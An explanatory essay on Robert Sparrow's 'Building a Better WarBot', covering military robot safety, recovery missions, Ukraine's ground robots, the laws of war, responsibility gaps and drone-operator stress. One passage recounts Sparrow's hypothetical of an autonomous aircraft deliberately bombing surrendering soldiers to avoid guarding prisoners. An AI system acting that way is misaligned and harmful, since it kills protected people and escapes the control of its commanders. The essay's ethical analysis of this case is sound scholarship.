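# Robert Sparrow's "Building a Better WarBot" and the Responsibilities of Military Robot Designers

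## What does the paper ask of designers, and when is a military robot safe enough to use?

Robert Sparrow's *Building a Better WarBot* is a philosophy paper about the ethical duties of people who design robots for war. Sparrow works at Monash University in Australia. The paper appeared in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, online in December 2008 and in print in June 2009. It is easily confused with his better-known *Killer Robots* (2007), in which he asks who could be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. A 2015 handbook reprint of the WarBot paper adds to the confusion because its new title, as listed in Sparrow's *Publications*, also begins with "Killer Robots".

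When Sparrow wrote, the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan with armed, uncrewed Predator and Reaper drones, and its troops were using ground robots to deal with roadside bombs. He names ten countries that were developing or deploying military robots, including Israel, South Korea, Denmark and India. He thought the military funded a large share of robotics research, "perhaps even the majority". Many engineers and programmers were therefore working on weapons or closely related technology, and he wrote the paper for them.

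An *unmanned system* is a military vehicle or weapon with no person aboard. Its *operator* is the person who controls or supervises it, often from far away, and a *designer* is any engineer, programmer or roboticist who helps to create it. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Sparrow notes that "uninhabited" would better describe a machine like the Predator, which a pilot flies over a satellite link from the American mainland, leaving "unmanned" for systems with no human involvement. He used "unmanned" for both because most of the literature did. But the vast majority of systems in 2008 were uninhabited in this sense, so most of what he says about safety concerns machines with a person at the controls.

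Sparrow lists the large questions about robot weapons (whether they make war more likely, whether they favor rich armies, whether they will set off an arms race towards autonomy) but sets them aside to focus on those that face "the designers of these systems *as designers*". Designers help decide how reliable a robot's radio link is, what its sensors show and what it costs, but not whether a country goes to war. Sparrow discusses whether engineers should take military work at all only in a footnote. He assumes that if there must be militaries, robots will have some ethical use in them.

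Sparrow sorts the designers' duties under two headings. "Building Safe Systems" covers the physical safety of operators and nearby troops, and the psychological strain on operators. "Designing for the Law of Armed Conflict" covers the international rules on how war may be fought, which he thinks will require a person to approve lethal force for the foreseeable future. He concedes that many of these issues also arise with cruise missiles, artillery and other long-range weapons, but argues that old problems are no less urgent for being old and that some become more serious when nobody is aboard. That seems right, though it means readers need to check how much of each argument is specific to robots.

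### The comparative standard

Sparrow asks that a military robot be as safe as a manned system that could do the same job about as well, not that it be absolutely safe. This means that routine use should not threaten operators' health more than the system it replaces did, and that operators should stay out of the enemy's line of fire as far as possible. Drones must be able to share the sky with military and civilian aircraft. Communication links must be robust enough to prevent accidents, and the system must reliably tell friend from foe. It must also be safe to use around enemy civilians. Sparrow expects all these requirements to become harder to meet as the machines act more on their own.

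Whether a robot is safe enough depends largely on what it is compared with. In bomb disposal, the alternative is a person walking up to a bomb. Even a clumsy robot that often fails is safer, because its failures destroy a robot rather than kill a person. Sparrow concludes that using robots to dispose of bombs and clear mines is "ethically mandated where possible". He was referring to the robots of 2008, and he expected the same reasoning to apply later to reconnaissance and to attacks on air defenses.

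Two years later, in the interview *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow attached two conditions to this. The robot must be able to succeed in the mission, and he thought robots could do so in fewer missions than enthusiasts supposed. There must also be no other ethical reason against using it, such as a likely breach of the law of armed conflict. He added a point that matters especially for designers: a weapon might be right to use once it exists and still wrong to develop, for instance because having it would make war more likely.

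Sparrow's standard needs interpretation when applied to the crash record of American drones. A Washington Post investigation, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014), found that more than 400 large US military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001. The Post reported the following year, as quoted in Roll Call's *When Drones Fall From the Sky* (2015), that drones malfunctioned less often than before but still crashed at a higher rate than other military aircraft. Drones failed Sparrow's test if safety means keeping the aircraft in the air, but the answer is less clear if it means keeping people alive. A crashing drone has no crew on board, though it may still hit someone on the ground or another aircraft. Sparrow's wording suggests the second meaning, since every item on his list is about harm to people.

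The case for the machines is harder to make on friendly fire. In April 2011 a Predator's missile killed a Marine and a Navy medic in southern Afghanistan, apparently because someone had mistaken them for insurgents. It seemed to be the first case of a drone hitting American troops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 U.S. troops killed by 'friendly fire' in Afghanistan* (2011). The incident shows that removing the pilot from the aircraft does not solve the problem of identification. But one incident cannot show that the Predator was worse than what it replaced, because manned aircraft have killed their own side too.

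A deeper problem is that the standard compares a robot with a manned system in the same role, but commanders who have robots change the roles. They send robots to places where they would not have sent people, and they make plans that depend on them. Sparrow's next argument is about this problem.

### Three ways in which robots endanger people

Sparrow accepts that military robots often keep soldiers out of danger, which is the usual argument for using them, but he describes three situations in which robots would endanger people.

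In one case, soldiers rely on a robot that fails. If a robot has swept a minefield, soldiers will walk across it. If robots are patrolling a perimeter, the people inside will act as though it is secure. A field where the robot missed a mine is more dangerous than an unswept one, because soldiers would not cross an unswept field with the same confidence.

In another, a commander sends people to defend, repair or recover a robot because it is expensive or because the enemy could learn something from capturing it. Sparrow thinks commanders will be tempted to do this, and may even be obliged to if the system is valuable enough and the apparent risk low enough. Armies recover manned vehicles too, but Sparrow expects more of these missions with robots because commanders will send robots further into danger than manned vehicles.

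The last risk concerns whole wars. A government may begin a war because it believes that robots can win it without casualties, then discover that it needs troops to win, or even to withdraw without disaster. This could happen because the robots malfunction, the enemy adapts, or the plan was bad from the start. Sparrow expected pilots and special forces to suffer the consequences.

Sparrow's evidence is thin. He reports a "suspicion" that recovery missions had already happened in Iraq and Afghanistan, given how much the Predator had flown and its price of more than $4.5 million. In a footnote he adds a second-hand report, from an article in *Aviation Week*, that a British major had testified that attempts to recover crashed "Pioneer" drones endangered soldiers' lives. "Pioneer" may be a mistake for Phoenix, the drone that British forces were flying in Iraq in 2003. The official British inquiry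 into the war reports in *Military equipment (post-conflict)* that, of 75 Phoenixes sent to the theater, 24 had crashed through a system fault by mid-April 2003 and enemy action had brought down seven more. These losses make the major's testimony plausible but don't confirm it.

### Cheap robots and costly robots

Sparrow objects to the obvious remedy of building robots that fail less, because reliability costs money and people will go out to save a costly robot. A cheap robot is easier to abandon but fails more often.

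The number of recovery missions equals the number of failures multiplied by the share of failures after which a commander sends someone to recover the robot.

| Invented case, 100 missions each | Failures | Share of failures that prompt a recovery | Recovery missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap robot | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Costly robot | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Costly robot on harder missions | 10 | 80% | 8 |

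The costly robot lets soldiers down a quarter as often but sends them out to recover it twice as often. Which robot is safer depends on how dangerous each event is. If the average harm is *L* from a let-down and *R* from a recovery mission, the total harm is 20*L* + 2*R* with the cheap robot and 5*L* + 4*R* with the costly one. The costly robot is therefore safer as long as a recovery mission is less than seven and a half times as dangerous as a let-down. That is a comfortable margin, so on these figures the case for quality looks good.

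The bottom row reflects the paper's further point that people give better robots more ambitious work and also trust them more. If harder missions double the costly robot's failures to ten, its total becomes 10*L* + 8*R*, and it is safer than the cheap robot only if a recovery is less than about 1.7 times as dangerous as a let-down. The harder missions remove most of the costly robot's advantage, even though the robot itself is no worse.

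Designers can also try to lower the costly robot's 80 percent recovery rate. Sparrow credits John Canning, an engineer at a US naval weapons center, with suggesting that anti-tamper measures would reduce what an enemy could learn from a captured machine. If such measures halved the recovery rate, there would be two recoveries per hundred ordinary missions, the same as for the cheap robot. But the costly robot's price would still be a reason to recover it.

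### Recovery missions after 2008

An incident in Iraq confirmed the basic mechanism seven weeks after the paper went online. On January 20, 2009, a Hunter drone with engine trouble made an emergency landing near Baji. Van Geete (2009) reports in *Full-spectrum of Aviation Brigade assets combine for UAV recovery mission* that the US Army sent scout and attack helicopters, a team of pathfinders, an infantry platoon and a recovery crew, who took off the wings and tail and loaded the fuselage into a Chinook. The brigade's commander wanted to find the fault and get the drone flying again. He also called it "relatively expensive" and said he would rather not leave it unguarded in the countryside. The drone was meant partly to keep people out of the war zone, but many went into it to recover the drone. Van Geete mentions no casualties.

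Price is not the only reason soldiers retrieve robots, however. In Kandahar in 2010, about ten soldiers walked out to fetch a Raven, a small drone, because they did not want the enemy to have it. One of them, a medic named Linehan, later compared it to a toy. In his account, *What Happened When I Was Ambushed By The Taliban* (All That's Interesting, 2016), the drone had come down only 200 or 300 meters from their outpost and they expected little trouble, but the Taliban attacked them with machine guns and a rocket-propelled grenade on the way back. This is one man's recollection on a popular website, but it suggests that soldiers do not always treat small drones as disposable.

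The opposite happened with a far more valuable aircraft. When a stealthy RQ-170 came down in Iran in 2011, American officials considered sending commandos to retrieve it, sending a team to blow it up, or bombing it. They did none of these. According to Defense One's *US weighed 3 options for destroying downed RQ-170* (2011), they feared that Iran would treat a raid as grounds for war. Sparrow's condition of high value and low *apparent* risk fits all three cases better than price alone. It also means that designers can achieve only so much by making a robot cheaper, because they have no control over how safe it looks to walk out and retrieve it.

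Hundreds of large drones crashed, and we can't tell from a handful of well-described recoveries whether commanders sent people after one wreck in ten or eight in ten.

### Ukraine and the expendable robot

The war in Ukraine is the largest trial so far of robots that armies expect to lose. Ground robots made 7,511 supply and evacuation runs in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to figures from Ukraine's DELTA combat system given in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). A Ukrainian commander quoted in Mukhina's *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (2026) said that robots near Kupiansk used to survive 12 to 15 missions but now survived three or four.

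Under these conditions Sparrow's prediction about recovery looks weaker, at least on the Ukrainian side. The 128th Mountain Assault Brigade uses drones carrying ropes and hooks to retrieve fallen drones from minefields. Its commander, quoted in DroneXL's *Ukrainian troops use drones to rescue drones* (2024), said that fetching them on foot "was not an option" because drones exist to preserve lives. But soldiers still have to handle some robots in the field. Gwara Media's *Ukrainian ground drone evacuates 9 wounded soldiers in Kharkiv Oblast* reports that when an evacuation robot fell into a snow-covered crater near Vovchansk in December 2025, a nearby mortar crew pushed it out. A reporter who followed a nearly 12-hour mission for Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire* watched soldiers drive the robot to its launch point in a pickup and meet it at night on its return. Sparrow's comparative standard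 has to count those drivers, because a robot that travels the last ten kilometers alone reduces soldiers' exposure to danger but doesn't end it.

Military robots still involve a trade-off between cost and reliability. Ground robots with analogue radios are easy to jam. Relayed networks and satellite links make them much more resilient, but Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that these upgrades raise costs significantly, and that cost was already keeping many units from adopting the robots.

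Sparrow's warning about relying on robots has the clearest support. In August 2026, a Russian drone disabled a ground robot on its way to two badly wounded Ukrainian soldiers. Their company commander, Vladyslav Polskyi, then drove in without body armor in an unarmored pickup and brought them out, according to Euromaidan Press' *A Russian drone knocked out an evacuation robot*. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports Ukraine's claim that similar losses, on a larger scale, are forcing Russia to use troops and armored vehicles for supply runs again. The figure of over 4,000 is uncertain, because the Ukrainian General Staff's own count was 3,213 for the whole period since 2022.

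These cases are milder than Sparrow's minefield example, though. Without the robot, Polskyi or someone like him would have had to drive in anyway, so its failure mainly caused a delay and exposed a person to the danger he would have faced without it. A soldier who crosses a badly swept minefield is worse off than if there had been no robot. A person also doesn't always have to take over when a robot fails. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Ukrainian units got a wounded man out from behind Russian positions by robot on the eleventh attempt. Few commanders could have ordered that many attempts with human crews.

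The prediction about wars begun on the promise of no casualties remains largely untested. Sparrow's example in 2008 was Pakistan, where he thought Predator strikes could not defeat the Taliban and might cause enough anger to draw in American troops. By 2010 he believed drones had already made governments readier to attack there and in northern Africa. Even if he was right, that would support only half of the prediction, because the United States did not follow its drone campaign in Pakistan with a ground war. The war in Ukraine does not test the prediction either, because Russia invaded with soldiers from the start. The nearest thing to a test is a single assault in late 2026, which Axe (2026) describes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Russian drones defeated the assault, but Axe expected the loss to matter little, because Ukrainian factories were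 producing tens of thousands of such machines and a later attack of the same size might succeed.

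## Can a robot weapon obey the laws of war, and who answers when it does not?

Sparrow's second group of duties begins with two rules from the law of armed conflict. *Discrimination*, which lawyers also call distinction, requires attacking only legitimate military targets. *Proportionality* requires that expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the military advantage sought. Sparrow thought these rules were probably the main design challenge for future unmanned systems, especially those meant to act on their own.

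Sparrow granted that some weapons, such as anti-tank and anti-ship systems, may be able to tell military targets from civilian ones. But a target can stop being legitimate if its crew is trying to surrender or if it no longer poses enough of a threat to justify an attack. Whether this has happened depends heavily on context, as does the amount of force that a threat justifies. Sparrow thought it unlikely that machines could make these judgments reliably "for the foreseeable future", barring a remarkable breakthrough in AI. He concluded that there must be a *human in the loop*, a person who approves each use of lethal force.

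That person also needs enough information to judge. Drone operators in 2008 had a limited view of their machines' surroundings, so Sparrow suggests they may need independent sources of information about their targets, and communication systems that can carry it. An operator who sees only a man with a rifle on a screen cannot tell whether he is an insurgent or a guard at a wedding, so putting a human in the loop achieves little if the operator has to decide from that image alone.

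### Fences, bows and coded rules

Sparrow considers several ways to let a robot fire without approval. One is to keep civilians away from it. For example, armed sentry robots could patrol inside a fence with warning signs. He doubts that this would work reliably in wartime, and robots that can only operate where there are no civilians would have little military value.

John Canning, the naval engineer who suggested anti-tamper measures, wanted autonomous weapons to target enemy weapons rather than the people using them. In *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, Canning and Dabringer trace the idea to discussions with US Navy lawyers. The lawyers would insist on a human in the loop for any robot designed to target people, but thought autonomy might be acceptable if the robot targeted the "bow" or the "arrow" and not the "archer". Some weapons already worked this way, including Patriot missiles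 in one mode and a naval mine that attacked submarines but not surface ships.

Sparrow objects that carrying a weapon does not make someone a fighter, since in some places tribesmen carry AK-47s by custom. An attack on a weapon can also kill too many bystanders, for instance if the weapon is a mortar in a hospital car park. Canning's "dream machine" partly answers the first objection. It would walk up to a fighter, take his rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces, so a tribesman mistaken for a fighter would lose only his gun. But this works only for robots that can disarm people without hurting them. A robot that fired a missile at the mortar would still endanger the patients nearby.

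Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed to write the rules into the machine. He and his colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor" in simulation, which checks each attack before the robot can carry it out:

1. It blocks the attack if any coded prohibition applies, such as a ban on firing near a cultural landmark.
2. It also blocks the attack unless the mission's rules positively require one.
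3. It then searches through the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least other damage.
4. If even that damage is too great for the target's military importance, the robot does not fire.

The code even has the robot call friendly forces to take surrendered enemies prisoner. But the governor can only apply rules to facts it receives from other software, and Arkin's team assumed that accurate discrimination would be possible. Somebody must also decide how much damage is too much. Sparrow thought machines could make neither judgment, so the governor does not resolve his objection. Canning and Dabringer add that such complex software will almost certainly be delivered with bugs, and that a weapon which targets people autonomously would probably fail a legal review.

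### Are soldiers any better?

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) argues that robots need not be perfect because soldiers are far from perfect. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself. It need not feel anger or fear, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It could also avoid the mistake people make under stress of fitting new information to what they already believe. Arkin suggests this may have been a factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

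He supports this with a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

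These figures are disturbing, but the 10 percent is not a rate of unlawful killing, because "mistreated" included needlessly damaging property and hitting or kicking people. Arkin also has no matching figures for robots, and he lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. Sparrow's alternative to an autonomous weapon is a remotely operated one, whose operator, unlike a soldier on the battlefield, is not in danger and can often wait. Arkin's case against the remote operator therefore has to rest mainly on anger, bias and speed, rather than fear.

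### How the 2008 forecast has held up

Sparrow has since become more optimistic about discrimination. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), he accepted that existing systems could tell a tank from a civilian car or truck, and that in submarine warfare there may be no civilian targets to confuse with military ones. He also suggested that machines could find enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a meter of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But that test would also pick out the tribesman with the AK-47 in his own example, so it could work only where civilians do not carry guns.

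Sparrow expected machines to have difficulty recognizing surrender for perhaps several decades. The law forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. To obey this rule, a machine must notice that soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands, perhaps through smoke or in poor light. It must also work out what they intend, because the signals for surrender vary with the circumstances. Sparrow examined four remedies: human permission for each attack, tight limits on targets or munitions, "surrender beacons", and use only in certain domains. He thought none would fully succeed. He concluded that a weapon unable to recognize surrender could still be acceptable if it struck soon after launch, since its targets would have little time to surrender. A weapon that searches for targets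 for hours is much harder to justify.

Recognizing surrender is also only the first step. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into an attempt, its processing and its completion, so even when a drone correctly holds its fire, someone must still come and take the prisoners.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, argued that context often makes the decision easier for a machine. In a particular battle, every enemy tank, submarine or fighter aircraft may be a legitimate target, and they thought existing AI could distinguish these from civilian objects. This reverses part of the 2008 argument, which treated dependence on context mainly as an obstacle.

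The dispute continued into late 2025, when *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argued against critics who think autonomous weapons cannot recognise the subtle cues that identify civilians or soldiers trying to surrender. It acknowledged "very real limitations" but presented the weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare.

AI has also advanced enormously since 2008, so Sparrow's exception for a remarkable breakthrough may now apply. It is no longer safe to assume that machines cannot judge proportionality. But a machine that reasons well about a situation may still misperceive it if its camera is damaged or an enemy is trying to deceive it. The best test would be to compare how often autonomous weapons and human-approved attacks hit the wrong people under similar conditions. Until there is good evidence from such comparisons, Sparrow's rule seems a sensible precaution for attacks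 on people, though it is harder to defend for attacks on submarines or incoming missiles.

### What responsibility requires of designers

Even a good system will sometimes kill the wrong people, and Sparrow thinks it must then be possible to identify who was responsible. He thinks this requirement has three consequences for designers.

- **Blame for errors:** If a design error leads to the deaths of civilians or friendly troops, the designers are partly responsible for those deaths.
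- **Named responsibility:** Each function of the system, and the system as a whole, needs someone who is clearly responsible for it. Sparrow admits that this is ordinary good project management.
- **Traceability:** The machine needs robust communications with its operator and must record data on its operation, so that investigators can find out what went wrong.

Suppose a drone destroys a bus. The recordings might show that the sensor mislabeled the bus, that the operator ignored a warning, or that the radio link failed, and each finding would suggest that a different person was responsible. Without recordings, everyone involved could plausibly blame someone else.

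Sparrow adds that if a weapon can operate in a "fully autonomous" mode, responsibility must be assigned for what it does in that mode. The people responsible may include the commanding officer and the designers. This advice is surprising given his argument in *Killer Robots*.

### Does this contradict *Killer Robots*?

In the 2007 paper, Sparrow asks who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. In his hypothetical case, the aircraft has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners.

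The designers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after they leave home. The commander ordered the mission but did not control the machine's choice either. Sparrow thinks the machine can't be held responsible either, because punishment requires the capacity to suffer. The result is a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine does serious wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible.

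Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to be responsible for what they do. He believes we owe it even to our enemies that someone answer for their deaths. He therefore concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

The two papers are compatible if they are about different kinds of autonomy. *Killer Robots* is about machines that act on their own "desires", "beliefs" and "values" and can revise them. In the same paper, Sparrow accepts that a commander may be responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable, just as for artillery shells that land off target. The WarBot paper is mostly about existing systems, which Sparrow says lack the capacity for morally autonomous action. For those systems, assigning responsibility in advance makes sense.

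The fit is not perfect, because both papers use the phrase "fully autonomous" and neither gives designers a test for when a system qualifies. *Killer Robots* also allows that an army could insist on holding the commander responsible, but warns that this may be unjust to him. The WarBot paper recommends assigning responsibility but does not repeat the warning, though a footnote refers readers to the earlier paper. A designer who read only the later paper could easily think that naming someone as responsible solves the problem.

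### Critics of the responsibility gap

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. They think Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is at least negligent, and so is giving one to a nearly autonomous robot.

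They propose to treat robots like other engineered systems. A bridge has a required level of reliability, which they call its *tolerance level*. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and if it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over a bridge meant for five tons, the driver is to blame. But if it falls in a flood so rare that building for it would have been wasteful, perhaps nobody is to blame. For military robots, regulators would set the standard, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the robots within their limits. Even then, some civilians might die without anyone being to blame.

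That sounds like the responsibility gap under another name, so Simpson and Müller need to explain why it would be acceptable. They appeal to how risk is shared. They borrow the first three rows below from the philosopher James Lenman, who imagines a population of 20 million, and add the last.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
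| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but seems unfair, because it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would be if nobody acted. Policy G is also unequal but leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think killer robots could be like G, because the army's own soldiers would escape the risk altogether and enemy civilians would face less risk than they would from human soldiers. They accept robots only on this condition, and only if the remaining risk is as low as technologically feasible.

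This is a good answer if the condition holds. But as with Sparrow's safety standard, commanders may fight differently once they have robots. If robots halved the civilian deaths per attack and commanders ordered three times as many attacks, civilians would face one and a half times the original risk. Regulators would therefore have to look at the whole campaign, not just the machine's error rate. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons might make war too likely, and they do not claim to have shown that using them is right all things considered.

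Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think a person of high standing could volunteer. That person would sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots did, in exchange for a prestigious office. This reduces the unfairness to the commander, because the person held responsible has agreed to it. It would also give that person a strong reason to refuse unreliable weapons. But agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it, and punishing someone who had no control over the attack might not satisfy bereaved families.

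In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013), Merel Noorman argues that whether people are responsible for a robot's behavior depends on continuing negotiations among those involved, using the introduction of drones in the US armed forces as an example. On this view, a machine's autonomy does not by itself create a responsibility gap, because people can reorganize their work so that someone answers for what the machine does. This supports Sparrow's advice to allocate responsibility early, but it does not establish which allocations would be fair.

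### Whom do people blame?

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested public reactions to a case modeled on Sparrow's. They recruited 398 people online and analyzed answers from 307 of them (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory and a pilot who instead bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was an experienced human in some versions and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in others. Participants rated how wrong the act was, and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on seven-point scales.

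Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.58, 0.70 and 0.73 standard deviations respectively. The average responsibility rating for the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the versions.

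The AI's own rating was still above the midpoint in the United States and Germany, and did not differ significantly from it in Japan. This counts against Sparrow's remark in *Killer Robots* that we typically "baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine, but it does not refute his main argument, which is about whom we can *justly* blame. If he is right, the results are worrying, because people may punish a commander unfairly or let the guilty hide behind a machine. Kneer and Christen used a single scenario in three rich countries, and they did not ask how much blame the public would place on designers, the people Sparrow was writing for.

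### The pressure to remove the human

Sparrow did not expect the human in the loop to last. In the final footnote of the WarBot paper, he explains that the communication link to an operator is a weak point, so a robot that can work without the link is more likely to survive. Combat is also getting faster, and a weapon that waits for a person may lose to one that doesn't. He had argued in *Killer Robots* that once one country has such weapons, all the others will have a powerful incentive to get them.

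Sparrow wants designers to build in robust communications so that people can control the weapon and investigators can trace responsibility, but the enemy has good reason to attack those communications. Jamming has already disrupted ground robots in Ukraine. Recording data on board would help investigators if they could recover the wreck, but it would not restore human control during the attack.

A human can also remain in the loop without being in charge. Sparrow and Henschke contrast the "centaur", defense analyst Paul Scharre's term for a team in which humans direct machines, with the "minotaur", in which AI directs humans. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, software tells workers what to collect and where to find it. Sparrow and Henschke expect many military teams to be minotaurs, because AI is better at choosing targets and setting priorities than robots are at moving through mud or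 clearing buildings. They also think there will often be an ethical case for minotaurs, since faster decisions could protect soldiers and prevent friendly fire. A soldier who fires at whatever the system selects would formally satisfy Sparrow's 2008 rule but might exercise very little judgment, especially if operators come to rely too much on automation.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, so a commander can exercise this judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon, without approving each target. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some supervised defensive systems.

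The rules for a particular weapon can be stricter. The United States has a gun system that can shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells without human supervision. According to Sparrow and Henschke, military doctrine in 2023 still required a person to authorize it to fire, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

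## How does the design of a weapon affect the person who operates it?

Keeping a human in the loop helps only if that person is in a fit state to decide. Sparrow thought an unmanned system could harm its operator by making war too vivid, or harm people on the ground by making it too easy to kill them.

### Watching and taking part

Taking soldiers off the battlefield protects them from physical injury and some kinds of mental trauma. But Sparrow expected drones to bring a new strain, because the operator sits in a pleasant office while taking part in violence on a street far away. Soldiers in the field can prepare for combat by taking in their surroundings, and afterwards they can talk to others who were there. A Predator pilot in Nevada may watch people die and then drive home to his family. Sparrow cited press reports of exhausted crews and strained families, though he accepted that this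 might still be better than the stress of being in a war zone.

Sparrow distinguishes the trauma of witnessing terrible events from the trauma of taking part in them. The operator of an unarmed surveillance drone might see a massacre and be unable to stop it. The operator of an armed drone may also feel responsible for firing, or for not firing. Sparrow thinks regret over that decision is likely to be the most intense source of stress. Unarmed systems may therefore be less stressful to operate, unless they show atrocities in a way that makes the operator feel present.

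Sparrow rejects the idea that designers should give operators as much power as possible, because power creates new things to regret even as it lets operators prevent what would otherwise haunt them. An operator with a missile may save a patrol from an ambush, but may also kill a child standing nearby.

In Sparrow's view, the worst system is one that leaves operators believing they could have changed an outcome when they could not. Suppose a missile takes thirty seconds to arrive and an ambush is over in ten. An operator who doesn't know this may believe for years that he hesitated too long. Sparrow thought such cases were likely because many unmanned systems could do much less than the hype suggested. Most could not give a wounded person medical help, for example.

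Sparrow therefore wants operators to understand what their systems can do. Wrongly believing that nothing can be done would be easier on operators but worse for everyone else, because the operators would not try to help.

### What studies of drone crews have found

Sparrow called these remarks partly speculative because there was little unclassified research on military operators. Much more exists now, and most of it is less alarming than the early press reports.

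In a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, 4.3 percent reported moderate to extreme symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014) compares this with rates of 10 to 18 percent among military personnel returning from deployment and about 1 percent in drone operators' medical records. The gap between the survey and the records may mean that operators hide symptoms from military doctors, but it does not show how many cases doctors missed, because the survey measured current symptoms and the records counted new diagnoses.

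US Army drone operators were diagnosed with PTSD less often than other enlisted soldiers, even though they often support units they belong to and may know the people they see wounded. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) compared 2,856 operators with the rest of the Army's enlisted soldiers, 678,548 people in all, between 2012 and 2014. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 percent of the operators and 6.87 percent of the others. Operators were younger on average and a larger share had never been in combat, which accounts for some of the difference. After adjusting for these and other factors, operators were still 34 percent less likely to receive a diagnosis at any given time.

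They were also 35 percent less likely to be screened for PTSD, so some cases may have gone unnoticed. Those who were screened scored about the same as other soldiers after adjustment. Nelson and colleagues accounted for screening when they compared diagnoses, which makes missed cases less of a worry, but a soldier who avoids doctors altogether would not appear in the screening or diagnosis records.

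Time in the job may affect operators' mental health. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators and found no sign of clinical PTSD. But operators with more than three years in the job averaged 5.69 on a depression scale, compared with 2.58 for newer ones. Both averages are in the normal range, which runs up to 8. The difference could reflect burnout rather than anything the operators saw on screen, and the study had no comparison group from outside the drone squadrons. The operators were also volunteers from a small community, and some may have feared that others would recognize their answers.

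These results suggest that most operators do not develop PTSD, and that they are less likely to develop it than soldiers in general. They do not show whether operators fare better than the crews of manned aircraft, which is the comparison Sparrow's safety standard requires when a drone replaces a plane. They also provide little evidence about *moral injury*, the distress that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own values. A study called for in the US defense bill of December 2025 is supposed to cover both matters. According to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025), it would compare drone personnel, including the analysts who study the footage, with combat aircrews and people in non-flying combat roles. The Pentagon would have a year from the bill's enactment to report.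 A drone expert told DefenseScoop that the study was unlikely to cover short-range drone combat like that in Ukraine.

### Ukrainian operators

For *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life*, Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026) interviewed 39 Ukrainian veterans, 27 of whom had been in combat before they flew drones. Most did not describe striking the enemy as one of the main difficulties of the job. Some felt joy or relief that a strike had made their comrades safer, while others came to see strikes as routine work.

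Many operators found it hardest to watch when they could not help, as when reconnaissance operators saw infantry from their own side wounded, surrounded or under fire. One veteran said that the men he did reconnaissance with all wanted to train on strike drones. Another was most affected by flights to find and identify the bodies of people he knew. These accounts fit Sparrow's prediction about powerless witnesses, but they count against his suggestion that unarmed systems may be less stressful, because having no weapon was part of the problem for these operators.

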